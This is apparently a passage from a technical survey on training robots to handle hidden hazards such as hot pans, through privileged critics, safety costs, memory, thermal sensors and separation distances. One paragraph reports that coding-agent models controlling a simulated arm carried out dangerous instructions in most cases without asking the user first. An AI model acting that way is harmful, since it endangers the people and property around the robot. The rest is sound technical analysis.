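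Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, credit this repair to earlier work by Baisero and Amato. They describe the state-only critic as generally ill-defined unless the history already determines the state. Their own contribution is a proof that the critic may receive any extra signal $i$ that depends on the state, such as the temperature alone. Let $G$ be the total reward from now on, and let

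$$Q^\pi(h, i, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid h, i, a\right]$$

be its expected value given the history $h$, the signal and the action. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaged over the values of the signal that are possible for a given history, $Q^\pi(h, i, a)$ equals the ordinary estimate $Q^\pi(h, a)$. For a direct grasp, $0.05 \times (-100) + 0.95 \times 0 = -5$.
2. The policy's action probabilities depend only on the history, so for a given history the signal does not affect them.
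3. The average update to the policy is therefore the same with and without the signal:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(h, i, a)\, g(h, a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(h, a)\, g(h, a)\big].$$

Here $g(h, a)$ is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make action $a$ more likely after history $h$. The right side is the ordinary update, which raises the student's own expected reward. So a critic with exact values cannot train the student toward behaviour that only an informed robot could carry out. The critic can even use a teacher's recommended action as input, as long as the student doesn't have to copy it.

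The signal can make learning faster and steadier. When the temperature is unknown, the score after a direct grasp has a standard deviation of about 22 points. Given the temperature, the score is fixed at either −100 or 0, so the critic needs only a few examples of each. However, the proof doesn't show that the student will be more likely to try the water test, and a learned critic is never exact.

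Ebi and colleagues compared critics on twelve tasks that require memory or exploration, with 20 training runs each. In most tasks, a critic given the history and a well-chosen signal matched or outperformed one given the history and the full state. In Concentration, a card-matching game, the critic given the full state performed poorly, probably because most of the state was irrelevant.

They also propose a statistical test, run before training, of whether a signal helps predict future reward. In their experiment the test used 250 episodes of random behaviour. If only one pan in a thousand is hot, about 78% of samples of that size contain no hot pan, and temperature would then appear irrelevant in the test.

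### Privileged costs in PIGDreamer

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, applied privileged scoring to simulated robots that must reach goals without running into hazards. Each robot received a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. The method relies on world models, networks that learn to predict what follows each action, so that a policy can practise on predicted sequences. One world model learns from the images and a second from privileged information, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's true velocity. The policy uses only the first. The privileged information enters training in three places:

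- The networks that predict reward and cost at each step receive it.
- Both critics, one for reward and one for cost, receive it.
- An extra loss pulls the image-based description of the scene toward one computed from the image and the privileged information together.

A constraint on expected cost, with a limit of 2 per episode, governs the trade-off between reward and safety. Huang and colleagues compared the result with a student distilled from a privileged teacher under the same kind of constraint:

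| Task | Distilled student: reward | Distilled student: cost | PIGDreamer: reward | PIGDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 6.59 | 4.54 | 11.61 | 1.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.74 | 3.08 | 17.37 | 0.93 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.21 | 3.47 | 10.99 | 1.17 |
| PointPush1 | 12.26 | 12.37 | 17.10 | 1.15 |
| PointButton1 | 6.77 | 11.12 | 5.97 | 2.01 |

The distilled student exceeded the cost limit in every task. The gap is large enough to be convincing overall, but the individual numbers are less reliable because another comparison in the same paper lists PIGDreamer's cost on PointButton1 as 12.5, six times the figure above. The paper does not explain the difference.

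In three further tasks with four-legged and humanoid robots, PIGDreamer's use of privileged information improved reward but not safety. Its average reward was 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information, but its average cost was slightly worse, at 4.59 compared with 4.24. The student distilled from a privileged teacher did far worse than both, with a reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87.

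When Huang and colleagues removed the third use of privileged information, the extra loss on the image-based description, the method did only marginally better than with no privileged information. Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching the image network to infer hidden quantities from camera images. That can work for a hazard the robot has just driven past, but not for the temperature of a pan that looks the same hot or cold. For the pan, only the privileged costs and critics remain, which contributed less of the benefit.

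On PointButton1, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues then trained an agent that could act directly on the privileged information, and it did no better either. They conclude that the chosen information was not useful to the agent in this task, which has moving objects. This check is worth copying because if an agent with direct access to the information does no better, engineers have probably picked the wrong signal.

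### Does a camera-only robot underestimate risk?

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for privileged training. For a belief $b$ they compare two values:

$$V^*_{\text{asym}}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^*(s) \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{sym}}(b).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best score available to an agent that knows the state at every step, and $V^*_{\text{sym}}(b)$ is the best available to one that has only its observations. The paper concludes from the inequality between these values that privileged information in training gives better policies, and that agents trained without it tend to underestimate future risk.

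The inequality is correct for reward. In the pan example, with penalties counted as negative reward, the left side is −0.05 and the right side is −1.00. But a robot must know the temperature when it acts to score −0.05, so no camera-only student can reach that score, however engineers train the critic. The theorem compares two robots with different sensors, so it does not show which way of training the same robot is better.

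The conclusion about risk has a further problem, because Huang and colleagues apply a result proved for reward to cost. The proof takes the maximum value over actions at every step, but a safe robot looks for the lowest cost, and replacing the maximum with a minimum reverses the inequality. The expected cost per pan is 0.05 for the informed robot and 1.00 for the camera-only robot, so the expected harm is greater for the robot with less information. Keeping the maximum would describe a robot that chooses the most harmful action. Its expected cost would be 5.95 points per pan if it knew the temperature, since it would grasp every hot pan and fetch a needless mitt for every cold one, and 5.00 if it did not.

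When critics judge the same policy, the averaging result of Ebi and colleagues implies that a critic without the hidden information neither underestimates nor overestimates the risk on average. If a student always grasps directly, a critic with the temperature predicts a cost of 100 for hot pans and 0 for cold ones, which averages 5. A critic without it predicts 5 for every pan, which is wrong for each pan but correct on average. A camera-only critic may still underestimate a rare hazard because it has had too few examples. PIGDreamer's experimental results do not depend on the theorem.

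### When copying still wins

In walking experiments by Song and colleagues, DAgger did better than reinforcement learning when movements were predictable, and generally worse when the motors were noisy. They offer a theory to explain this. Suppose an image normally identifies the state but may be misleading with probability $\delta$. If the state changes predictably, each new image adds to the information from earlier ones, and mistakes soon become rare. The ideal student's total loss is then at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the episode lasts.

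If the state changes at random, old images become less useful. In the extreme case, each step brings an entirely new state, and only the current image helps. A student that mistakes the state on 1% of its images will then make at least one mistake in about 39% of 50-step episodes, no matter how many past images it stores. Reinforcement learning can train the student to choose actions that do well on average across the likely states, whereas copying the teacher reproduces its confident action for one of them.

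The reinforcement learning in these experiments used no privileged information, even in its critic. The experiments therefore compared copying a teacher with learning from reward alone, and a critic with privileged information might have increased the advantage of learning from reward.

Song and colleagues also found that the teacher best suited to an environment is not always the best one to copy. They trained teachers with five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the environment had no noise.

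This is probably because a teacher with unsteady motors can't safely base its actions on tiny differences. With steady motors, it might pass a person at full speed when they are 1.1 metres away and swerve at 1.0. A camera-based student often can't tell these distances apart, so it copies a mixture of the two behaviours. With unsteady motors, the teacher keeps well clear in both cases, and the student can copy that. Motor noise would not help with the pan, because a jolt to the arm doesn't change the pan's temperature. The teacher would still grasp cold pans directly.

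### Mixing copying and reward

Several methods combine the two kinds of training, using the teacher for speed and the reward to correct what copying gets wrong. Weihs and colleagues decide between them separately in each state. Their method, ADVISOR, adds an auxiliary policy that has the student's inputs and learns only by copying. Where it reproduces the teacher's action, the student copies too. Where it fails, the student learns from reward. The training loss is

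$$w(s)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} + (1 - w(s))\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s) = \exp\!\big(-\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \Vert \pi_{\text{aux}}(o))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the student stops trusting the teacher.

This method found the code in Poisoned Doors and earned the full 1 point, while other combinations of copying and reward averaged −0.17 at best. In simulated homes, the method reached a given position in 88.2% of trials, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for copying alone. When the robot had to find an object instead, reward alone did slightly better, at 31.6% against 29.9% for the method.

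The weighting rule does not fully protect the student from a rare hidden hazard. The auxiliary policy fetches the mitt for 5% of pans. When a pan is cold, it agrees with the teacher 95% of the time, and with $\alpha = 4$ the weight on copying is $0.95^4 = 0.81$. When a pan is hot, the weight is $0.05^4$, which is almost zero. The student therefore learns from reward on hot pans but mostly copies the bare-handed grasp on cold ones, although the images are identical. If the reward loss is the expected number of points lost, the copying and reward terms balance when the student fetches the mitt for 84% of pans, so it burns its gripper on 16% of hot pans.

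Weihs and colleagues mention a variant that would close this gap by measuring the largest disagreement among all states that produce the same observation. One hot pan is then enough to switch off copying for every pan that looks like it, and the student learns to always fetch the mitt.

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, use a fixed mixture. A vision-language-action model, which they leave unchanged, proposes a short movement, and a small second policy adjusts it to avoid obstacles. This second policy is the student. It trains on

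$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + 0.1\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}} \Vert \pi_{\text{teacher}}).$$

In a task of stowing household objects, removing the teacher reduced average success from 63% to 14% and raised the collision rate in scenes with obstacles from 15% to 37%. But the teacher's only privileged information concerned the object to pick up. Teacher and student both received the position and size of every obstacle, so the student could fully copy the teacher's caution. The experiment is therefore good evidence for copying a teacher that has more information about the task, but it provides little evidence about copying one that has more information about hazards.

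The effect of a fixed weight such as 0.1 also depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the teacher for the pan chooses correctly 99% of the time and the student trains on this loss. If the penalties are 100 points for a burn and 1 for fetching the mitt, the student fetches the mitt almost every time. Dividing both penalties by 100 doesn't change the decision problem, but the copying term then dominates the loss and the student fetches the mitt for about 2% of pans.

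### Safety costs for vision-language-action models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied cost-based training to vision-language-action models. They specified what counts as unsafe, provoked unsafe behaviour, and then trained the model with constrained reinforcement learning. For mobile robots that fetch and carry, *SafeVLA* reports 83.58% lower safety costs and a 3.85% gain in task performance. *ShieldVLA* lists *SafeVLA*'s five hazard categories as corners, blind spots, fragile objects, dangerous equipment and critical points.

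Blind spots are the closest category to a hidden hazard, and no category is specifically about heat. A more recent benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), includes heated cookware, energised appliances and unsafe proximity to heat among its 13 categories. A simulator can penalise a robot for touching such an object even when the camera image does not show the hazard.

Some newer methods give up this advantage. *ShieldVLA* has a vision-language model rate each camera frame for safety, with questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. Across five environments, it reports 57% lower costs than SafeVLA and a higher success rate. The ratings don't require access to the simulator state, but a hot pan and a cold pan that look alike get the same rating. *SafeDojo* has a similar limitation because its video model predicts costs from what the scene looks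 like. For the student to learn about a hidden hazard, the cost has to come from something that can detect the hazard.

### Rare hazards, heavy penalties and base rates

When a hazard is rare, the student is rarely penalised for it. Suppose one pan in 10,000 is hot and a burn carries a penalty of 50,000 points, so a direct grasp still loses 5 points on average. If the student practises in batches of 4,096 simulated kitchens, about two thirds of the batches contain no hot pan, and in those the bare gripper scores better than the mitt. When a burn does occur, its penalty outweighs thousands of earlier results. A privileged critic learns more from each burn because it can attribute the penalty to the pan's temperature, but it still needs burns to occur in training.

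Engineers can make hazards more frequent in training by provoking unsafe behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues do, or they can reuse the few bad outcomes they have. *ShieldVLA* stores past experience and trains its safety critic on it repeatedly because, according to the paper, new experience contains too few unsafe moments.

Large penalties have a different drawback. Suppose a robot has to move bare wires, one in 200 of which is live. The penalty is 10,000 points for a shock and 20 for an unfinished job. Touching a wire then carries an average penalty of 50 points, so the best camera-only policy never touches any of them, although 199 out of 200 are harmless. Refusing is the right choice given the robot's sensors and these penalties, so adjusting the training won't produce a better one.

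A robot can also freeze because it never learned the task. It is clumsy early in training, and heavy collision penalties may teach it to keep still before it first completes the task. Collision rates alone would hide this failure. When Zou and colleagues removed the guidance from the vision-language-action model, their student hit moving obstacles in 1.6% of trials in a cube-picking task, compared with 31.2% for the full method. But it never picked up the cube, while the full method did so without a collision in 41.5% of trials.

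With a limit on average harm, engineers don't have to choose a penalty, but a student that can't see the hazard takes its permitted risks at random. If engineers permit two burns per hundred pans and 5% of pans are hot, the fastest student that stays within the limit grasps 40% of all pans with a bare gripper. *VLSA* (2025) objects more generally that this kind of training makes safety a soft goal, and argues for explicit constraints while the robot is running. Such constraints need a measurement of the hazard at that moment, but the robot can't measure whether the pan is hot.

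The student's caution depends on how common the hazard was in the simulator, though a reward-trained student is less sensitive to this than a distilled one. In the pan example, the reward-trained student learns to fetch the mitt whenever more than 1% of the simulated pans are hot, so it behaves the same at 5% as at 60%. The share does matter for the cupboard, where only one pan in a thousand is hot. If engineers raise this to one in ten in the simulator to get enough burns, the student will fetch the mitt every time, almost always needlessly.

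Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results. Because hot pans are a hundred times too common, they count each hot-pan result at one hundredth of its value and each cold-pan result at 1.11 times its value. A direct grasp from the cupboard then loses 0.10 points on average, which is the correct figure, and the student learns to grasp without the mitt. The correction is only as good as the estimate that one pan in a thousand is hot, which has to come from real kitchens.

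## Recovering hidden hazards through memory, context and added sensors

A student that can't tell hot pans from cold ones has to accept either some burns or many unnecessary trips to get the mitt. Better evidence reduces both. The robot's past readings contain some of that evidence, general knowledge about kitchens can supply more, and new sensors can measure some hazards directly. Hazards that still remain hidden call for a fixed precaution.

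### Inferring friction from the last half second

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot without a camera to adjust to floors and loads it could not measure. The name stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation. The method relies on the fact that a leg never moves exactly as the policy commanded, and that the difference depends on friction, load and motor strength. It works as follows:

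1. In simulation, an encoder network compresses 17 privileged numbers, including the friction and the load's mass, into a summary of eight numbers, $z_t$.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a walking policy that receives this summary and the robot's own readings.
3. A second network, $\phi$, learns to estimate the summary from the last 50 readings $x$ and actions $a$, which cover half a second:

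$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2.$$

4. During this training the robot walks on the network's own estimates while the simulator supplies the correct values, much as in DAgger.
5. On the real robot, the estimates replace the privileged summary. They update ten times a second, and the walking policy acts a hundred times a second.

In simulated tests where conditions changed during the walk, a policy given the true summary of those conditions succeeded in 76.2% of runs, and one given estimates from half a second of history succeeded in 73.5%. A policy trained to cope with every condition without estimating any of them succeeded in 62.4%, and Kumar and colleagues describe it as very conservative. The estimates therefore recovered about 80% of the improvement that privileged information gave over this policy.

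They then poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the oily patch in 90% of runs. In the run they analysed in detail, the estimates changed only after the feet had started to slip. The robot then recovered its gait, and the estimates continued to reflect a slippery floor.

The readings carry information about the floor under the robot's feet but not about the next metre. Until the robot first slips, the history of readings is the same whether or not there is oil ahead, so the oil is a hidden hazard until then.

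### When the first contact is too late

Whether a robot can afford to discover a hazard by touching it depends on how much it can still do afterwards. On a level floor, a wheeled robot that brakes as hard as the floor allows stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second on a dry floor with $\mu = 0.6$, this is about 9 centimetres. On oil with $\mu = 0.05$, the lowest value in the training range of Kumar and colleagues, it is about 1 metre. If the wheels reach the oil half a metre from a person, even an instant and perfect estimate of the friction comes too late.

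At 0.35 metres per second, the highest speed their training rewarded, the stopping distance on the same oil is only 12 centimetres. So a slow robot can learn about the floor from a slip that would cause an accident at a higher speed.

Slowing down does not help with a live wire, because the first contact delivers the shock. Before gripping a pan that might be hot, however, a robot could check the temperature by touching the steel with a small probe, which would add a second or two.

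### Remembering what the camera saw earlier

A camera-based student can also use its history to track objects that have gone out of view. In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand had to pick a named object out of clutter. The teacher received the object's exact position and size. The student received a 3D point cloud from a depth camera, in which an image-segmentation model had marked the object's points. The marks disappeared whenever something covered the object and were sometimes wrong.

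Three kinds of student learned from the same sort of teacher with DAgger. The success rates for lifting the object in simulation were:

| Policy | From a table | From a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Student with a short convolution over recent observations | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Student with an LSTM, a network that carries a running memory | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| Student with a transformer, which compares all stored observations | 88.3% | 85.5% |

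The networks differ in more than memory length, so the table alone doesn't prove that memory made the difference. A more direct test varied only how much history a student could use, and the student's imitation loss fell as the history grew. On the real arm, the two stronger students succeeded in 44 of 80 trials with objects on a tabletop, well below their results in simulation.

This works because the camera has usually recorded the object and objects rarely move by themselves. Memory can likewise help with a pan that the robot saw on a lit burner, but it has to last much longer. Suppose the pan starts at 200 °C in a 20 °C room and the temperature difference shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every ten minutes. The pan then takes about 15 minutes to cool to 60 °C. A student receiving ten images a second would have to use about 9,000 of them to connect the pan on the table with the burner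 it came from. It would be simpler to have a separate program store when each pan was last on a lit burner and pass this to the student as an extra input.

### Estimating heat from the rest of the scene

If the robot arrives after someone has moved the pan, its memory contains nothing useful. General knowledge may still help, since a pan beside a plate of steaming food is more likely to be hot than one hanging on a hook. Vision-language models have learned many such associations from large collections of images and text. In principle, they can supply the base rate for scenes the engineers didn't anticipate.

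Recent benchmarks mostly don't test whether models can recover hidden hazards. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a model that takes an image and a proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, the type of risk and the objects that cause it. In one example, a plant stands above a power strip, so watering the plant is risky but moving the power strip out of the way is safe. They trained versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 image-action pairs with synthetic images, and tested them on 329 pairs with real photographs.

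Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 58.4% of the test pairs correctly, GPT-5.1 55.8% and the larger EMBGuard model 54.3%. People reached 85.6% on a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini's main problem was false alarms. It labelled 83.3% of the safe pairs as risky. If about half of the test pairs were safe, it must have caught nearly all the risky ones to reach 58.4% overall. A warning from Gemini would then multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.2, compared with 16 for seeing the pan on a lit burner in the earlier example. A factor of 1.2 would raise a probability of 5% to about 6%.

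A warning also has to identify the right danger. When Choi and colleagues gave planning models the correct type of risk and the correct objects, the models chose the same precaution as human annotators in 90.4% of cases, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

EMBGuard's training images include scenes without any hazard, but when a scene was meant to contain one, a filtering step discarded the image if the dangerous arrangement was not visible. EMBGuard therefore had no training examples of hazards that were not visible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a hazard outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove.

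*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can warn of an accident in time. It used 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K and others from a video generator. Annotators marked when the robot's movement first pointed toward danger and when harm became hard to avoid. A warning counted as timely if it came after the first moment and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

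| System | Gave any warning | Warned too early | Warned in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Every video contains a hazard, so a system that always warned would score 100% in the first column. The early warnings are a better guide to false alarms, although annotators differed by about a second on average over when the danger began. In HD-Guard, the system that Pu and colleagues propose, a fast model screens each frame and passes doubtful cases to a slower one. On hazards involving heat, electricity or chemicals, HD-Guard made none of the reasoning errors that they found in single models. However, its written instructions include rules for several such dangers, such as that a sealed container in a microwave may explode. It also missed one hazard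 because the slower model receives only the latest few frames and the evidence was in earlier ones.

The benchmark's hardest category includes what Pu and colleagues call latent risks, but anyone who knows some physics can often recognize these risks from the image. For example, a viewer can infer the danger of microwaving a sealed container because both objects are visible. A model can't deduce from the image whether a dry steel pan is hot, even if it knows physics, so it can only estimate how often such pans are hot.

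A test of that ability would score probabilities. Let $q$ be the model's estimate for a set of identical-looking pans, $p$ the true share of hot ones, and $H$ equal to 1 for a hot pan and 0 for a cold one. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - H)^2\big] = (q - p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. This is the same averaging that made the distilled student approach hot pans too fast, but here the average is the correct answer. The robot can then weigh rare but serious burns properly against the cost of the mitt. With the earlier threshold of 1% for fetching the mitt, an estimate of 0.5% for pans that are hot 5% of the time would still lead to burns. Neither benchmark measures errors of this kind.

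The models in these two benchmarks are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones don't reliably act on what they can see either. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, let GPT-6 models control a simulated robot arm by writing code. Some of the instructions were harmless on their own but dangerous in the scene, such as turning on a cooker with an empty pot on it. On these tasks, the models reached an unsafe state in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning effort, and they never asked the user first. Sun and Zhang did not separately ask the models whether each scene was dangerous, so the models may have had the knowledge without applying it.

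### Drawing heat and radiation into the camera image

Engineers can also give the robot a sensor for the hidden quantity, as Safe-Night VLA did with its thermal camera. A policy that has never received thermal images normally needs new demonstrations and more training to use them. In *Seeing the Invisible*, Son and Zhang (2026) avoided this retraining for a four-legged robot that follows plain-language directions, such as going through a door and turning left. They left the robot's vision-language-action model unchanged. Because the model can already avoid visible obstacles, they draw a false wall into the camera image on the side where the heat or radiation is, and the model steers away from it.

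The robot carries two thermal cameras and a gamma-ray detector. A program divides the thermal view into four regions, two at the sides and two in front. If the hottest point on one side is 30 degrees hotter than the hottest point in every other region for half a second, the wall appears on that side. A heat source straight ahead therefore produces no wall, and neither do two equally hot sources on opposite sides.

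A radiation source is harder to locate because the detector measures only the level at its own position. Small networks trained on simulated radiation fields infer the source's direction from how the readings change as the robot moves. They inferred it correctly in 12 of 14 short real-world tests.

On two navigation benchmarks with imaginary hazards, the wall steered the robot the intended way in 84.9% and 83.2% of cases. It also increased the robot's rate of failing to reach its goal by about 7 and 8 percentage points. When the program detects no hazard, it draws no wall and the robot behaves as before.

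Son and Zhang then tested the robot with real sources. Its closest distance to a heat gun rose from 1.06 to 1.53 metres, and to a room heater from 0.79 to 1.54 metres. In one test with uranium rods, peak radiation above the natural background fell from 93 to 46 counts per second. In another it fell only from 149 to 137, because a box shielded the detector from the source until the robot was almost past it. A detector that measures at a single point can confirm that the robot is in a radiation field, but may give little warning before the robot enters one.

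### Thermal cameras for robot arms

Son, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoAct*, gave thermal images to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. A separate vision-language model divides each request into short steps, and the arm's model carries them out. It learned from 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, they trained another version with a colour camera in place of the thermal one. The success rates over ten trials for the steps that depended on temperature were:

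| Step | Colour cameras only | Colour and thermal |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup of warm water | 40% | 90% |
| Pick up the cold cola | 70% | 90% |
| Pour an ingredient into the right drink | 40% | 60% |
| Take the overheated battery off a conveyor belt | 30% | 80% |
| Turn off a hot hair straightener | 30% | 90% |

The belt held three batteries, so the colour-only result for that step is close to chance. The thermal version did slightly worse at some steps where temperature was irrelevant, such as picking up a cable. Son and colleagues suggest that the outside colour camera had also helped the arm judge depth.

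The thermal images use a colour scale that runs from 20 to 35 °C. If readings above 35 °C all take the brightest colour, as is usual with such scaling, a cup at 40 °C and a pan at 200 °C look equally hot. This range works for finding the warmest cup, but a robot that must avoid burns would need one that extends well past 60 °C.

In *Thermo-VLA*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed humanoid on tasks that need more reasoning about temperature. Their model measures temperature relative to the background and splits the thermal image into a map of cold things and a map of hot things. The instruction determines how strongly each map affects the visual features that guide the arms. On the four tasks that depended on temperature, the model had an average success rate of 86%, 18 percentage points higher than a model that received the thermal image as just another picture.

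One task was to remove a cage with a simulated dead mouse, recognisable by its lack of body heat. Thermo-VLA succeeded in every trial. The simpler model succeeded in 55%, and some of its failures occurred because it chose the warm animal. Both models had difficulty distinguishing iced coffee from cool coffee.

The most useful test for safety swapped the temperatures of familiar objects, so that milk, which had been hot in training, was cold and cola was warm. Thermo-VLA's success rate fell to 60%, and the simpler model's fell to 10%. A rate so far below chance suggests that the simpler model mostly chose by appearance and treated the milk as hot, although the thermal image showed it was cold. When Chen and colleagues switched off the thermal signal inside Thermo-VLA, it could still grasp and place objects but chose the right one only about half the time.

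Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it. If nearly every pan on a stove is hot in training and every pan on a table is cold, a student with a thermal camera can keep its loss low by relying on location and ignoring temperature. Including hot pans on tables and cold pans on stoves in the training data would make the thermal image necessary.

### Why a steel pan can look cool

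A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and calculates a temperature from it. The result depends on emissivity, $\varepsilon$, which is how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. A surface with low emissivity also reflects the radiation of its surroundings. If the camera assumes a perfect emitter, it reports roughly

$$T_{\text{reported}}^4 \approx \varepsilon\, T_{\text{pan}}^4 + (1 - \varepsilon)\, T_{\text{room}}^4,$$

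with temperatures in kelvin. A rough black pan has an emissivity of about 0.9, so at 200 °C in a room at 20 °C it appears to be at about 190 °C. Polished steel has an emissivity of around 0.1, and at the same temperature it appears to be at about 55 °C. A robot that fetches the mitt for anything above 60 °C would grasp this pan with a bare gripper.

A cold steel pan can also look hot to an infrared camera because it reflects the glow of a burner beside it. Correcting for emissivity requires knowing the material and whether the surface is clean, and with shiny metal a small error in emissivity causes a large error in temperature. A patch of matt, heat-resistant paint on the pan would give the camera a reliable surface to measure. Otherwise the robot needs a contact thermometer. Son and colleagues describe an earlier system that uses an infrared camera for a rough estimate and a contact sensor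 in the gripper for the precise temperature.

### Sensors in the room

Thermal cameras also detect people, but like colour cameras, they can't see through a shelf. A sensor elsewhere in the room may have a clear view. In a factory cell, a laser scanner near the floor commonly monitors the area around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies cells in which the robot slows down when someone enters an outer warning field and stops when they enter an inner protective field. The scanner acts on the robot directly, so this protection doesn't depend on whether the robot's policy learned to detect people.

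Depth cameras can locate separate parts of a person's body. *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) describes a system that lets engineers set a different minimum distance for the head than for the wrist. Proximity sensors on the robot's surface cover the space that its arm hides from a camera. All of these sensors measure a person's position with some error and delay, so the robot has to keep enough distance to allow for both.

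### The distance a robot must keep from people

The six-term minimum distance discussed earlier comes from the specification ISO/TS 15066, which calls it the protective separation distance. According to Bajrami and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, refines the calculation. With the terms for movement written out, the distance is

$$S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

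Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, and $T_r$ and $T_s$ are the robot's reaction and braking times. As before, $S_s$ is the stopping distance, $C$ the allowance for reaching, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ the position errors.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates this distance for the UR10e, a widely used robot arm, moving at 5 metres per second. The arm reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops within another 0.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.166 metres. The arm travels 0.020 metres before it begins to brake and another 0.050 metres while stopping. Its position error is negligible, so the total is 0.236 metres before adding $C$ and $Z_d$.

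The stopping distance in this example looks too short. A robot that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second to zero in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which raises the total to 0.436 metres. If the sensor's estimate of the person's position could be off by 10 centimetres, and the sensor could also fail to detect a reach of 20 centimetres, the robot must keep about 0.74 metres away.

Delay adds even more to the required separation between robot and person than position error does. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), which locates workers by radio, treats detection delay as a separate source of uncertainty. For the UR10e at full speed, each tenth of a second of delay adds $(1.6 + 5) \times 0.1 = 0.66$ metres. HD-Guard takes 3.1 seconds on average to return a result, and a person could have walked 5 metres in that time. A model that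 slow can help the robot plan, but the scanner is still needed.

### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

The same rule can cover a person whom no sensor has detected. If somebody might be behind a shelf, engineers can measure the distance to the shelf's edge and treat it as the distance to a person about to walk out. Bajrami and colleagues solve the separation rule for the highest speed that a given distance permits. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate $a$, with $S$ for the available distance and all position allowances combined in $C$, this is

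$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h.$$

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) builds a limit of this kind into the planning of a robot arm's movements. For a mobile robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the permitted speeds are:

| Distance to the shelf's edge | Speed with a 0.3 m allowance | Speed with a 0.5 m allowance |
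|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.09 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.74 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |

A margin learned by copying can be much smaller than one set by an explicit rule. If a fully informed teacher slows from 1.0 to 0.2 metres per second only when somebody is behind the shelf, which is 5% of the time, the student passes at 0.96, the same average as with the pans. At a distance of 1 metre, the explicit rule with the smaller allowance permits 0.35 metres per second, and that limit does not rise when people are rarer in the training data. A safety engineer can also check each term of the rule separately, but can find the margin inside a neural network only by testing it. Building a margin into the teacher narrows the difference, but the student still copies that margin imperfectly.

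Engineers can use both by letting the student choose its speed and capping it at $v_{\max}$. The cap can be too high if someone moves faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second, as a running child does, or if the robot doesn't recognise the shelf as a place where someone could be hiding.

### What too much caution costs

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the explicit rule. The robot has to stop about 0.6 metres from the shelf, so it could never pass through a narrow aisle with a blind corner. It would also move slowly past every shelf in a locked storeroom. If the robot turned to look, or had a sensor on the far side of the shelf, it could drive on once the space was known to be empty.

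Bajrami and colleagues measured part of this cost in two working factory cells. They recorded where people walked over several shifts and counted how many stops each possible protective field would have caused. A large field allows the robot to move fast, but people who are only passing by keep stopping it. A small field causes fewer stops but may force the robot to move more slowly. Their method picks the field with the lowest combined loss,

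$$c_s\, \hat\lambda + c_p \left(1 - \frac{v}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right),$$

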